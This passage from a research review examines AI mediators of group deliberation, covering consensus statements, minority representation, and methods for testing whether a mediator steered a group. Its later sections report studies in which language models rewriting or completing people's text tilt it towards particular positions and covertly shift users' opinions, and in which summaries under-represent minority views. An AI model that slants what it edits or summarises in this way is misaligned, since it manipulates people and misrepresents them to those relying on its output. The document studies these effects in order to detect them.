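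They also raise two problems that the experiments did not test. The system assumes that people describe their opinions sincerely, but with a real decision at stake, Edith might claim to be more strongly opposed than she is in order to pull the statement her way. And in much larger groups, a system that maximises endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". (A later section covers what happens when consensus becomes the target.)

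### Separating reasons from wording

To find out why mediated groups converge, researchers could randomly assign groups to read different parts of what the mediator produces. The housing association might use these arms:

| Arm | What tenants read | What a rise in agreement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | Nothing | Panel conditioning or less noisy answers |
| Original opinions | Their neighbours' opinions, unedited | Exposure to others' views and reasons |
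| Polished opinions | The same opinions, each rewritten clearly by the AI | Clearer presentation of each view |
| Conclusion only | A fluent group statement with the reasons removed | Wording, or deference to a group position |
| Reasons only | The statement's reasons as a plain list, with no conclusion | Persuasion by the reasons |
| Single author | The full statement, presented as one tenant's opinion | Content, without the authority of the group |
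| Full mediation | The full statement, presented as the group's | All of these together |

Every participant who reads a text should also write a critique of it and read a second version, so that the arms take similar time and effort. Participants should rate their agreement with a fixed position statement, because the text differs between arms.

Suppose agreement rises by 8 points with full mediation, 7 with the conclusion only and 1 with the reasons only. Most of the effect would come from reading a confident text written as if on the group's behalf. If the conclusion alone raised agreement by 1 point and the reasons alone by 7, most of the effect would come from the reasons. To test Sætra's worry about neutrality, the association could also tell half of the full-mediation groups that a person had written the statement.

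These comparisons need large samples. In the first cohort, the standard error was 1.9 points with about 290 discussions. Based on that figure, each arm would need about 1,000 discussions to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two arms. At three questions per group, that is roughly 340 groups, or 1,700 people, per arm. An organiser who can't run all the arms should start with the conclusion-only and reasons-only versions, because they separate the two explanations most directly.

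Even the reasons-only arm would not show whether people had responded to good reasons. To test that, the association could give one tenant in each of half the groups a true and important fact, such as the engineer's finding about the flue, and one tenant in each of the other groups an equally vivid claim that is false but easy to check. Everyone would have a chance to check the claim and would learn the truth afterwards. If the mediator's statement passes on both claims and both shift opinion equally, the group is responding to whatever the text contains. If only the true claim lasts, the process can to some extent separate true claims from false ones.

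### Trials in which groups can be wrong

Some trials of AI facilitators have planted facts in a similar way, using a task called a hidden profile. Each member of a group receives some facts that the others lack, and the facts point to the right choice only when the group combines them. Because the task has a right answer, researchers can check whether the group agreed on it. The AI in these trials joins a live discussion instead of writing a consensus statement.

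In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. If each advantage counts as +1 and each drawback as −1, the full set of facts gave the cities scores of 6, 2 and 0, but the facts any one member held made the city that scored 2 look best. The researchers randomly assigned each group to get no help, a one-time reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator that encouraged everyone to contribute and kept track of pros and cons.

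Groups with the AI shared more information, mainly because the least active members contributed more. But neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly changed the final decisions. Better information sharing alone therefore does not show that a group based its conclusion on the evidence.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, where 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates. The AI, which did not know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. In some groups it wrote to everyone at once, and in others to each member privately. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 percent of groups with either version, compared with 32.6 percent without the AI.

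Information sharing explains only part of this. Groups whose AI wrote to everyone disclosed an average of 2.3 of the private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unassisted groups. Groups whose AI wrote to members privately disclosed an average of 1.9, which was not a significant increase over unassisted groups, yet they were right as often as the groups whose AI wrote to everyone.

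The AI also made groups more likely to be unanimous, whether they were right or wrong. In the private version, it multiplied the odds of a unanimous vote by about 4.1. If half of the unassisted groups were unanimous, about 80 percent of the groups in the private version would have been, and the share of unanimous groups that were right would have risen only from 65 to 70 percent. If 40 percent of the unassisted groups were unanimous, that share would have fallen from 82 to 77 percent. An organiser deciding whether to trust a consensus should therefore report how often unanimous groups are right, as well as how often groups are both unanimous and right.

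The two trials differed in group size, task, AI model and style of facilitation, so it is unclear why decisions improved in only one. A plausible reason is that the AI in the second trial was instructed to argue against an early consensus, while the facilitators in the first were not. A trial that varied only this instruction could test that explanation.

### Trials without a right answer

On policy questions, researchers usually have to settle for measuring how much opinions converge. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people in one of three conditions prepared for a group discussion with an AI that helped them reflect. The distance between the most extreme opinions in each group shrank during the discussion in all three conditions, by 0.56 after AI-guided reflection, 0.45 after a static version of the exercise and 0.37 in the third. The average direction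 of opinion change did not differ between conditions.

That result is some evidence that the AI did not push everyone towards one side. It doesn't show that reflection made people more responsive to evidence, since an AI could also soften strong opinions by making every position sound reasonable. The measure is also fragile because it depends on only two members of each group.

Agreement can also be too high at the start of a trial to rise much. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups had five minutes to decide how to divide money between charities. Everyone had the same information about the charities, and many groups largely agreed from the start, so even an excellent facilitator could not have raised agreement by much. The trial also had no human facilitator for comparison. An organiser should choose questions participants already disagree on and make sure some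 participants know things that others don't.

A group statement can be judged by the range of arguments it includes, as well as by how far members agree with it. In two experiments described in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), small groups spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare. At two, five and eight minutes, a bot in some groups added arguments that nobody had yet made. The bot broadened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI. Organisers could measure a group statement's range in a similar way by listing the distinct arguments in members' opinions and counting how many appear in the text.

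## Checking whether a statement represents the minority

A group statement can get a high average rating even if one member rejects it. Suppose the mediator shows the five residents two drafts, and they rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

| Draft | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Edith | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install heat pumps next year | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
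| Install them once bills are capped | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |

The "next year" draft has the higher mean and would win a vote four to one, but only the "capped" draft is acceptable to all five.

A mediator could instead choose the draft with the highest minimum rating. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that the 2022 forerunner of the Habermas Machine was tried with a range of rules, from weighing everyone equally to a "Rawlsian" rule that counts only the most dissenting member. Under the Rawlsian rule, the "capped" draft would win. But Edith could also dictate the outcome by rating everything except her favourite at 1, so the minimum is better used as a warning sign than to pick a winner.

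Even Edith's 4 doesn't show that the text represents her. An organiser has to check separately whether the text mentions the minority's view, whether it gives that view due weight, and whether minority members would accept the text as theirs. "Most residents want heat pumps, though some have concerns" mentions Edith's view but gives it almost no weight. A long paragraph about running costs would give opposition plenty of weight, but Edith would not accept it as hers if she is worried about the building work.

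### Measuring weight with text embeddings

Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to measure the weight of minority views in group statements. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line through the embeddings from the "disagree" stance to the "agree" stance and scored every opinion and group statement by its position along that line. They found that 96 percent of the group statements fell within the range of their own group's opinions.

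They modelled each statement's position as a mix of the two camps:

statement = *w* × minority position + (1 − *w*) × majority position

Suppose the line runs from 0 (against heat pumps) to 1 (in favour), Dev and Edith's opinions average 0.2, and the other three average 0.8. A statement at 0.56 gives the minority a weight of 0.4, which matches its share of the group. A statement at 0.74 gives it only 0.1.

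On average, the minority made up 29 percent of a group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts. After participants wrote critiques, its weight rose to 0.36 in the revisions, a small shift of about 7 percent of the distance between the camps. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and the revision then moves towards the minority.

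The test is limited because the line captures a text's stance but not its reasons. "Residents should wait, because gas may get cheaper" could have exactly the same position on the line as Edith's opinion without containing anything she said. A careful account of both sides could also have the same position as one vague sentence.

The scores are noisy too. Participants' positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with their ratings of the position statement, so they account for about 41 percent of the variation in those ratings. That is good enough for an average over hundreds of statements, but not for judging a single one. An average weight of 0.36 could also hide large differences between groups, because the average would be the same if half the groups gave their minority a weight of 0.60 and the other half gave theirs 0.12.

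In two less favourable results from the previous section, outside raters found the AI's statements no better than the human ones at including the minority's view, and majorities grew more often than minorities did. Random changes of opinion alone should make minorities grow more often, because the majority has more members who might switch sides. The real pull towards the majority is therefore probably stronger than it appears from the raw counts.

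That pull towards the majority isn't necessarily unfair, since the majority may have had better arguments. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no detectable link. Their measure of leaning was noisy, so this is only weak evidence that the statements' slant didn't matter.

### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

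The evidence is less favourable when language models summarise many opinions. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions such as tipping and refugee policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated how well an AI summary reflected it. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

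For two of the questions, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions per question and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries were worse at representing people who said yes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

The researchers then looked at all ten questions, this time using software to pick out unusual opinions as the minority. The gap averaged 0.036, compared with 0.001 for people chosen at random, and it appeared in every model. On the five-point scale the human raters used, 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point.

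The scoring model's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, and the model may be worse at matching unusual opinions with any text. The gap also shows only that people in the minority would see less of themselves in the summary, and they may still have got their fair share of it. If 5 percent of people hold a view, a summary that gives it 5 percent of the space will reflect those people less fully than everyone else.

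These findings are compatible with the result for the Habermas Machine because that system handled about five opinions at a time, chose among drafts by predicting how each member would rank them, and let members object. An organiser who pastes 300 comments into a chatbot has none of those protections.

The order of the comments can also matter. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. They used another model to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared it with the original speech. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured late speakers and entirely left out many from the middle of the debate. GPT-5 showed little bias by speaking order.

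Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias, but summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries in stages reduced it. Zhu and colleagues, however, found no consistent order effect when they tested two models on up to 1,000 short comments, so the problem seems to depend on the model and the material. An organiser can check for an order effect with little effort by summarising the comments in several random orders and seeing whether the minority's main points appear every time.

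### Letting a minority block a draft

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that lets even a slim majority override everyone else. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that this leaves the minority's influence to chance. They point out that the weights Tessler and colleagues measured hold only on average, and they want a guarantee for every group.

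One proposal, which builds on work by the economist Hervé Moulin, gives each coalition veto power in proportion to its size. A coalition that makes up a share *s* of the group can block a draft if its members all prefer more than a share 1 − *s* of the available drafts to it. For example, 30 percent of the group can block a draft if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the drafts to it.

Suppose the mediator writes 16 drafts about heat pumps, numbered from most to least favourable. Ana, Ben and Carla prefer the low-numbered drafts, and Dev and Edith prefer the high-numbered ones. Under the Schulze method, draft 1 wins because three of the five residents prefer it to every other draft.

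Dev and Edith are 40 percent of the group, so the proportional veto lets them block any draft if they both prefer at least ten others to it. That rules out drafts 1 to 6. The other three residents can block any draft if they all prefer at least seven others to it, which rules out drafts 8 to 16, leaving only draft 7. It is closer to the majority's end, but it is no longer the majority's favourite. The residents could reach the same result by taking turns to cross out their least favourite remaining draft, three times each.

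Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules using an AI model that played 100 people ranking 100 statements. They gave each rule only 20 of the people's rankings of 20 of the statements, then measured how far the strongest objecting coalition exceeded the threshold for a veto. For statements on abortion, the average was 0.1 percentage points for a veto-based rule, 1.1 for the Schulze method and 8.7 for plurality voting, in which each person names one favourite. The Schulze method doesn't guarantee a statement that no coalition could veto, but it usually came close, at least with simulated voters.

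Asking a language model to write the common ground directly was riskier. When all the simulated voters were conservative and GPT had seen only the 20 sample statements, its statements on abortion exceeded the threshold by 23 points on average. Giving it descriptions of the voters reduced this to 11 points. Chooi and colleagues had expected this kind of problem because developers train these models to suit the general population.

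A veto only helps if the mediator has written a better draft. If none of the 16 drafts mentions the building work, Edith can block the ones she likes least and still end up with one that leaves out her concern. The organiser should therefore check the whole set of drafts for missing concerns before anyone votes.

### Proportional guarantees for sets of statements

A group that doesn't need a single text can publish several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) defines when such a set represents people fairly. If *n* people share *k* statements, each statement should represent about *n*/*k* of them. The set is fair if the organiser can assign people to statements this way without leaving a group of at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate another statement at or above some level, but who each rate their assigned statement below that level.

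Suppose 20 tenants will publish five statements, so each statement represents four people. Sixteen tenants favour heat pumps and four oppose them. Everyone rates statements from their own side at 6 and statements from the other side at 2.

| Statements in favour | Statements against | Does the set pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No: the four opponents would all prefer a statement against |
| 4 | 1 | Yes |
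| 3 | 2 | No: four supporters have to share a statement against |

The last row shows why each statement has to stand for an equal number of people. Without that condition, the set would pass because every tenant could find a statement they liked, but readers would think opposition was twice as common as it is. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) argues for keeping the condition when statements differ in cost, using a similar case in which two opinions with unequal support take up equal space.

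*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how to build such a set. One language model proposes a statement, and another predicts how strongly each person would support it. The *n*/*k* people who support the statement most then count as satisfied. The system adds the statement to the set and repeats the process with the remaining people.

The guarantee covers only groups that are large enough for the number of statements published. Three opponents among the 20 tenants would have no claim to a statement, however strongly they felt, unless the organiser published at least seven. The guarantee also depends on how well the model predicts people's ratings, so the organiser should ask tenants to rate the final set themselves. The set may contain no common ground, so although it can show a council what the tenants think, it can't settle which boiler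 the landlord should buy.

### Speaking through an AI

A text can include a minority's view without making its members feel represented. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 24 groups of four people in Korea. In each group, three people played senior employees and one played a junior. Their instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The seniors decided together whether the junior deserved a bonus, so disagreeing with them felt risky.

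Each group had two online discussions, one without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority. In the rest, it also accepted private messages from the junior, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this feature. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, and how much they typed.

| Measure | No AI | Counterarguments only | Counterarguments and relayed views |
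|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors who could speak through the AI felt less safe expressing dissent, even though nobody could trace their messages to them. Interviews suggest this was because some seniors paid little attention to the AI, and the juniors then watched the group dismiss their arguments. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." In a shorter paper on the experiment, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) argue that protecting people's anonymity can take away their sense of having spoken for themselves.

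The researchers report that relaying views increased participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed about 23 percent more characters than in discussions without AI, but this increase was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and they didn't send significantly more messages. Only 12 juniors used the relay, so the size of the other effects is uncertain too, although the drop in psychological safety was statistically clear. About 80 percent of the groups' final decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

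The Habermas Machine also rewords people's views, but everyone's opinion goes through it and nobody has power over anyone else's pay. The juniors' experience may therefore not apply there, and is more relevant to a workplace or a housing association where some members depend on others. An organiser there could test whether the AI label is the problem by telling some groups that the AI's messages may include a colleague's view. That might make seniors listen, but in a group with only one junior it would also reveal who was speaking.

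### Checks an organiser can run

Endorsement by subgroup is the easiest check. Suppose 142 of 200 tenants start out in favour of heat pumps and rate the final statement at 6 on average, while the 58 who start out against rate it at 3. The overall average is 5.1, which looks like broad agreement. The organiser should report both subgroup averages, along with the share of each subgroup that rated the statement below the midpoint. (A later section covers the online platform Polis, which builds support across groups into its scoring.)

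The organiser should define the subgroups by the private survey that people answered before they saw any drafts. If final opinions define them, opponents who changed their minds will count as part of the majority, and the minority will include only those who didn't, which will make the process look worse for the minority than it was. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the average for 58 people has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. In groups of five, the minority may be one person, and publishing its average would reveal that person's rating, so the organiser should pool results across groups.

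To check for reasons as well as stance, the organiser can ask everyone at the start to name the one point that any fair statement must include. Two people from outside the group then read the final text and mark which of those points appear. If the statement includes 80 percent of the majority's points and 30 percent of the minority's, it has left out much of what the minority wanted to say, wherever it falls on a scale from agree to disagree.

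Before people in the minority sign off on a statement, the organiser should ask them two separate questions: "Does this text describe your view and your main reason fairly?" and "Do you agree with its conclusion?" If Edith answers yes to the first and no to the second, the statement has represented her well without persuading her. If she answers no to the first and yes to the second, she may have changed her mind, or she may be giving way. The organiser should ask in private, because signing in front of the neighbours would bring back the pressure of a show of hands.

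If Edith says the description is wrong, she should be able to correct the sentences about her own view but not rewrite the conclusion. This protects her from misrepresentation without letting one person hold up the group.

Members who still disagree should be able to publish a dissent next to the group statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that a prompt could make the Habermas Machine highlight areas of disagreement, and its output might serve as a first draft of the dissent. The dissenters should write or approve the final wording, since one junior in the Korean experiment complained that the AI had conveyed an idea "too formally". The published version should include the number of people who support each text, so that readers don't assume the two camps are the same size because the statements are the same length.

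The organiser should announce before the discussion starts that participants can publish a dissent. Knowing this may make it easier for them to resist pressure for a united front, like that in the British Columbia assembly. If the minority's endorsement is low and nobody submits a dissent, someone outside the group should ask its members privately why not.

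## Testing whether the mediator steered the group

A group statement can include every member's view and still push the group in one direction. The mediator decides which points go in, what comes first, how to word a compromise and what the group votes on. These choices can steer the group even if the mediator never argues for a position or writes anything false.

### Two accurate summaries of the same opinions

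Suppose the five residents write these opinions about heat pumps:

- **Ana:** Yes. They cut emissions, and the old flue fails a safety rule.
- **Ben:** Yes, as long as a grant covers half the cost.
- **Carla:** Probably yes, but I'd like to see a year of bills from a similar block.
- **Dev:** No. I don't trust them in January.
- **Edith:** No. My husband is ill, and the building work would be too much for him.

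One mediator writes: "Most of us favour heat pumps, which would cut emissions and replace a boiler whose flue fails a safety rule. We should apply for a grant and plan for winter performance, bills and disruption."

Another writes: "Four of us have conditions or objections. We are concerned about winter warmth, disruption to a resident who is ill, the cost, and the lack of bills from a similar block. Some of us also want lower emissions and a safe flue."

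Both summaries are accurate and mention the same six points, but a landlord who read only the first would probably order heat pumps, and one who read only the second would probably wait. In a one-sentence summary, the mediator would also have to drop most of the points, and could truthfully write either "three of five are in favour" or "four of five have conditions or objections".

The wording of a compromise can decide what happens if the facts are unclear. "Install heat pumps unless the costings reveal a problem" and "keep gas unless the costings show a clear saving" both require costings. If the costings are ambiguous, the block gets heat pumps under the first wording and keeps gas under the second.

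The choice of ballot question matters just as much. "Install heat pumps if a grant covers half the cost" would probably pass 3 to 2, with votes from Ana, Ben and Carla. "Wait for a year of bills from a similar block" would probably also pass 3 to 2, with votes from Carla, Dev and Edith.

A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with either mediator's work, so to detect steering, an organiser has to compare what happens to groups with different mediators.

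### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

In 2004, people across São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off Central Africa, met to discuss how to use the oil revenue it expected. The organisers assigned discussion leaders to the meetings at random, which allowed researchers to measure how much the leaders mattered. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) reports that for many of the outcomes, who led the meeting accounted for more than a third of the variation between meetings.

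That is a large effect. If leaders really account for a third of the variation, two leaders picked at random will typically produce outcomes about 0.65 standard deviations apart.

Some of that third may be chance, however. If *N* meetings share *L* leaders who have no influence at all, the leaders will still appear to explain an average of

(*L* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

of the variation. With 10 leaders and 60 meetings, that is 9/59, or 15 percent. Humphreys and colleagues have published a note on interpreting their figure, along with confidence intervals. Anyone repeating the analysis can shuffle the leaders' names across meetings thousands of times to see how large a share chance alone produces.

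Randomly assigning mediators to groups is the strongest test of steering because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. If mediators choose their own groups, one who favours heat pumps may end up with tenants who already want them. Even a mediator who didn't choose the group will write a draft more favourable to heat pumps if its members already favour them. When an organiser assigns mediators by lottery, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so any systematic difference in where they finish must come from the mediators.

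The lottery does not show how mediators influence people. Leaders can affect a meeting's recorded outcome just by how they write it up, so organisers should also compare participants' confidential answers. Leaders don't always have this much influence. In Tanzania, for example, Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that the trained facilitators influenced participants.

The biggest limitation is that even a lottery cannot reveal an influence all the mediators share. Sanders's suspicion about liberal-minded organisers had the same problem.

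### The Habermas Machine's two checks

This limitation is serious for an AI mediator because the same system can write for every group, as if one person had led every meeting in the country. Tessler and colleagues could not compare mediators in this way, so they compared the drafts that the Habermas Machine wrote for different groups.

The first check, mentioned earlier, found no detectable link between majority-leaning statements and movement towards the majority. A group's lean was the share of its statements that fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. The slope linking lean to movement was 0.058 (standard error 0.07, *p* = 0.37).

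The second check used the virtual citizens' assembly, where opinion had shifted in the same direction across groups on several questions. They calculated the share of statements on the "agree" side of the median and tested whether that share predicted how many people moved towards agreeing. The slope was 0.11, again with a standard error of 0.07 (*p* = 0.152).

Tessler and colleagues say the second result is evidence against bias in the model having driven the shifts. In their summary, they write that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which is a firmer conclusion than the data support.

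One problem is that the second slope is imprecise, with a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both variables are proportions, as the description suggests, the top of that range would mean that 25 percentage points more people moved towards "agree" in groups whose statements all leaned that way than in groups whose statements never did. If the true slope were the estimated 0.11, a study of this size would fail to find a significant effect about 70 percent of the time. Noise in the scores, which come from text embeddings, would also pull the estimated slope towards zero.

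A more basic problem is that a slope depends on differences between groups. Suppose the model tilts every statement towards "agree" by the same amount, and every group's average rises by half a point as a result. The regression has no neutral groups to compare them with, so it finds no slope and treats the half-point as part of the background. Even if the drafts vary a little, the estimate will be imprecise, because its standard error is roughly

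(unexplained variation in movement) / (spread of lean × √number of discussions)

where both kinds of variation are standard deviations. Halving the spread of lean doubles the standard error.

A significant slope would also have been hard to interpret. If a group's members gave unusually good reasons for agreeing, those reasons might have both led the system to write statements that leaned towards "agree" and moved the members that way. Only randomly assigning the lean could separate this explanation from steering by the mediator.

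The direction of the assembly's shifts is weak evidence about whether the mediator steered the group. Opinion moved towards agreeing with the position statement on all five questions with some evidence of a shift. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. A mediator with a general tilt towards "yes" could produce that pattern. A simple left-wing tilt fits less well, because support grew both for easier asylum and for encouraging national pride. Opposition to free childcare from birth also rose, from 33 to 41 percent, although that shift was not statistically significant.

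### Models that tilt what they edit

A general tilt towards "yes" is plausible because researchers have found one in other language models. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve the writing of social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. The researchers then used text embeddings to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

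One model, Gemma 3 12B, made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism. Models from the other four families had broadly similar tilts, though a few of these tilts were too small to distinguish from zero. The main analysis covered only rewrites that stayed on the author's side of the issue, so many authors might not have noticed anything wrong.

A model's stated opinion poorly predicts its tilt. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and on atheism they were in opposite directions.

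A small tilt can grow if people keep reading rewritten versions of each other's views. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by assuming that the AI system changes an opinion *x* into

*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

where *ν* is the position that the system treats as neutral and *m* is how much of the original opinion survives. Each person then forms a new opinion by combining their starting view, with weight *λ*, and the rewritten views of others, with weight 1 − *λ*.

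Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, *m* is 0.9, *ν* is 0.8 and *λ* is 0.2. A single rewrite turns 0.5 into 0.53, a change hardly anyone would notice. After two rounds the group's average is 0.54, and it eventually settles at about 0.59, three times as far from 0.5 as a single rewrite would move it. This is a model of a social network, and a real group might stop listening or push back. But it shows why an organiser should check the tilt again after each round of revisions.

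Participants often won't correct the mediator's tilt themselves. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political proposals, and an AI model wrote a paragraph for them based on what they provided. They could edit the paragraph until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23 percent of the time, and most changes were minor. Most of the paragraphs may have been accurate, but an organiser shouldn't treat a lack of edits as proof of accuracy.

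### Assistants with a deliberate slant

Other researchers have deliberately slanted a model to test whether it changes people's opinions. Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

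Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an assistant suggested how to complete their sentences. In a survey afterwards, those who had used the biased assistant held opinions closer to its position. The shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, and it also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of the suggested words.

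The suggestions influenced people more than similar content presented as static text, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift. Most participants didn't notice the bias. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that three quarters of users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. An organiser therefore can't rule out steering by asking participants whether the mediator seemed fair.

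A chatbot can also bring a group together without favouring either side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people talked with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed with them or gave a balanced view. The share who changed their opinion was 59 percent with the disagreeing chatbot, 31 percent with the balanced one and 33 percent with the agreeing one.

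In a divided group, the disagreeing chatbot would push supporters towards opposition and opponents towards support, so the two camps might move closer together without changing the average. A check that looks only for a left-wing or right-wing tilt would miss this. However, the experiment is small, and it counted changes of opinion based on what people said in the chat, so some may only have been humouring the chatbot.

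These experiments show that a slanted model can change people's opinions, but they don't show that a mediator designed to be fair will do so. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in which an AI system's suggested rephrasings of people's messages improved conversations between political opponents but did not shift their policy attitudes.

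### A chatbot told to stay neutral

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, published in October 2026, tests a chatbot under strict instructions to be neutral. It could not argue for or against a policy, praise or criticise the user's position, or try to make the user less extreme. It mainly asked users what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason.

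The researchers randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes using this chatbot, answering the same reflection questions in writing, or watching an irrelevant video. Participants then discussed, in groups of three, either work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

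An AI model scored the discussions on measures such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those after the video and 0.27 higher than those after written reflection. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group.

The chatbot also affected when people changed their ratings of the policy. Before the discussion, 30.1 percent of chatbot users changed their rating, compared with 23 percent after written reflection and 17.4 percent after the video. By the end, ratings in the three conditions had changed by almost the same total amount, 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale.

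The researchers take these similar totals as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer anyone. The totals can't show that, because people can move equally far in opposite directions. The earlier finding that the average direction of change did not differ between conditions is better evidence. Participants turned against facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements by about a third of a point, but so did those who only watched the video. Without the video group, a critic could have blamed the chatbot for both shifts.

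Random assignment makes this a better test than the Habermas Machine's slopes, but it could still miss a modest effect. Each policy had roughly 130 people per condition. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 points on a single policy. That difference is as large as the shifts themselves. The researchers acknowledge that even a carefully designed "neutral" AI might steer people unintentionally.

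It is also unclear whether the neutrality instructions made any difference, because no group used the same chatbot without them. Adding such a group would show whether the instructions prevent steering or whether seven minutes of questions wouldn't steer a group anyway.

### Tests an organiser can run

The housing association could start by randomly assigning several mediators to its groups. These might be two AI systems from different companies, one of those systems with different instructions, and a trained person. It should assign them after tenants have written their opinions, then compare the tenants' confidential ratings of a fixed position statement at the end. Because the group is the unit of analysis, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two mediators takes about 64 groups per mediator. In some groups, tenants should read one another's original opinions without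 a mediator, since comparing these groups with the rest could reveal a tilt that all the mediators share.

Deliberately slanted drafts provide a benchmark. The association would randomly give some groups the mediator's ordinary drafts, some a version slanted towards heat pumps and some a version slanted against them, all factually accurate. Suppose the groups' final average ratings are 5.5, 5.8 and 4.6. The ordinary drafts' position between the two slanted versions is

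(5.5 − 4.6) / (5.8 − 4.6) = 0.75

If the slants are equally strong, a neutral draft should score about 0.5, so this result suggests a lean towards heat pumps. But the ordinary drafts' 0.3-point lead over the midpoint has a margin of error of about 0.3, given 60 groups per version and a standard deviation of one point between groups.

The benchmark also makes a null result easier to interpret. If the two slanted versions produce clearly different ratings and the ordinary drafts produce ratings halfway between, the test was sensitive enough to detect steering and detected none. If the slanted versions make no difference to the ratings, either the drafts have little influence or the slants were too weak to reveal it.

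*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar comparison. The model had instructions to argue one side of a proposal in some conversations, and instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally in others. Anyone who slants drafts on purpose should tell participants beforehand that some may be slanted, show them the other versions afterwards, and keep the results out of any real decision.

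A blind comparison of drafts is the easiest test to run because it needs no discussion groups. The association asks several models and a person to write drafts from the same opinions. It then removes the writers' names, shuffles the drafts and asks equal numbers of supporters and opponents which side each draft favours. It can also swap which side is in the minority. If two opponents among five residents get 25 percent of the text, but two supporters among five get 40 percent, the model's drafts favour heat pumps.

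Models from different companies can share a tilt, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they are neutral. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar tilts across five families of models, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that all 18 models it compared represented minority opinions less well. The comparison should always include drafts by people, ideally one by a supporter and one by an opponent.

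## Discounting agreement that comes from a shared AI model

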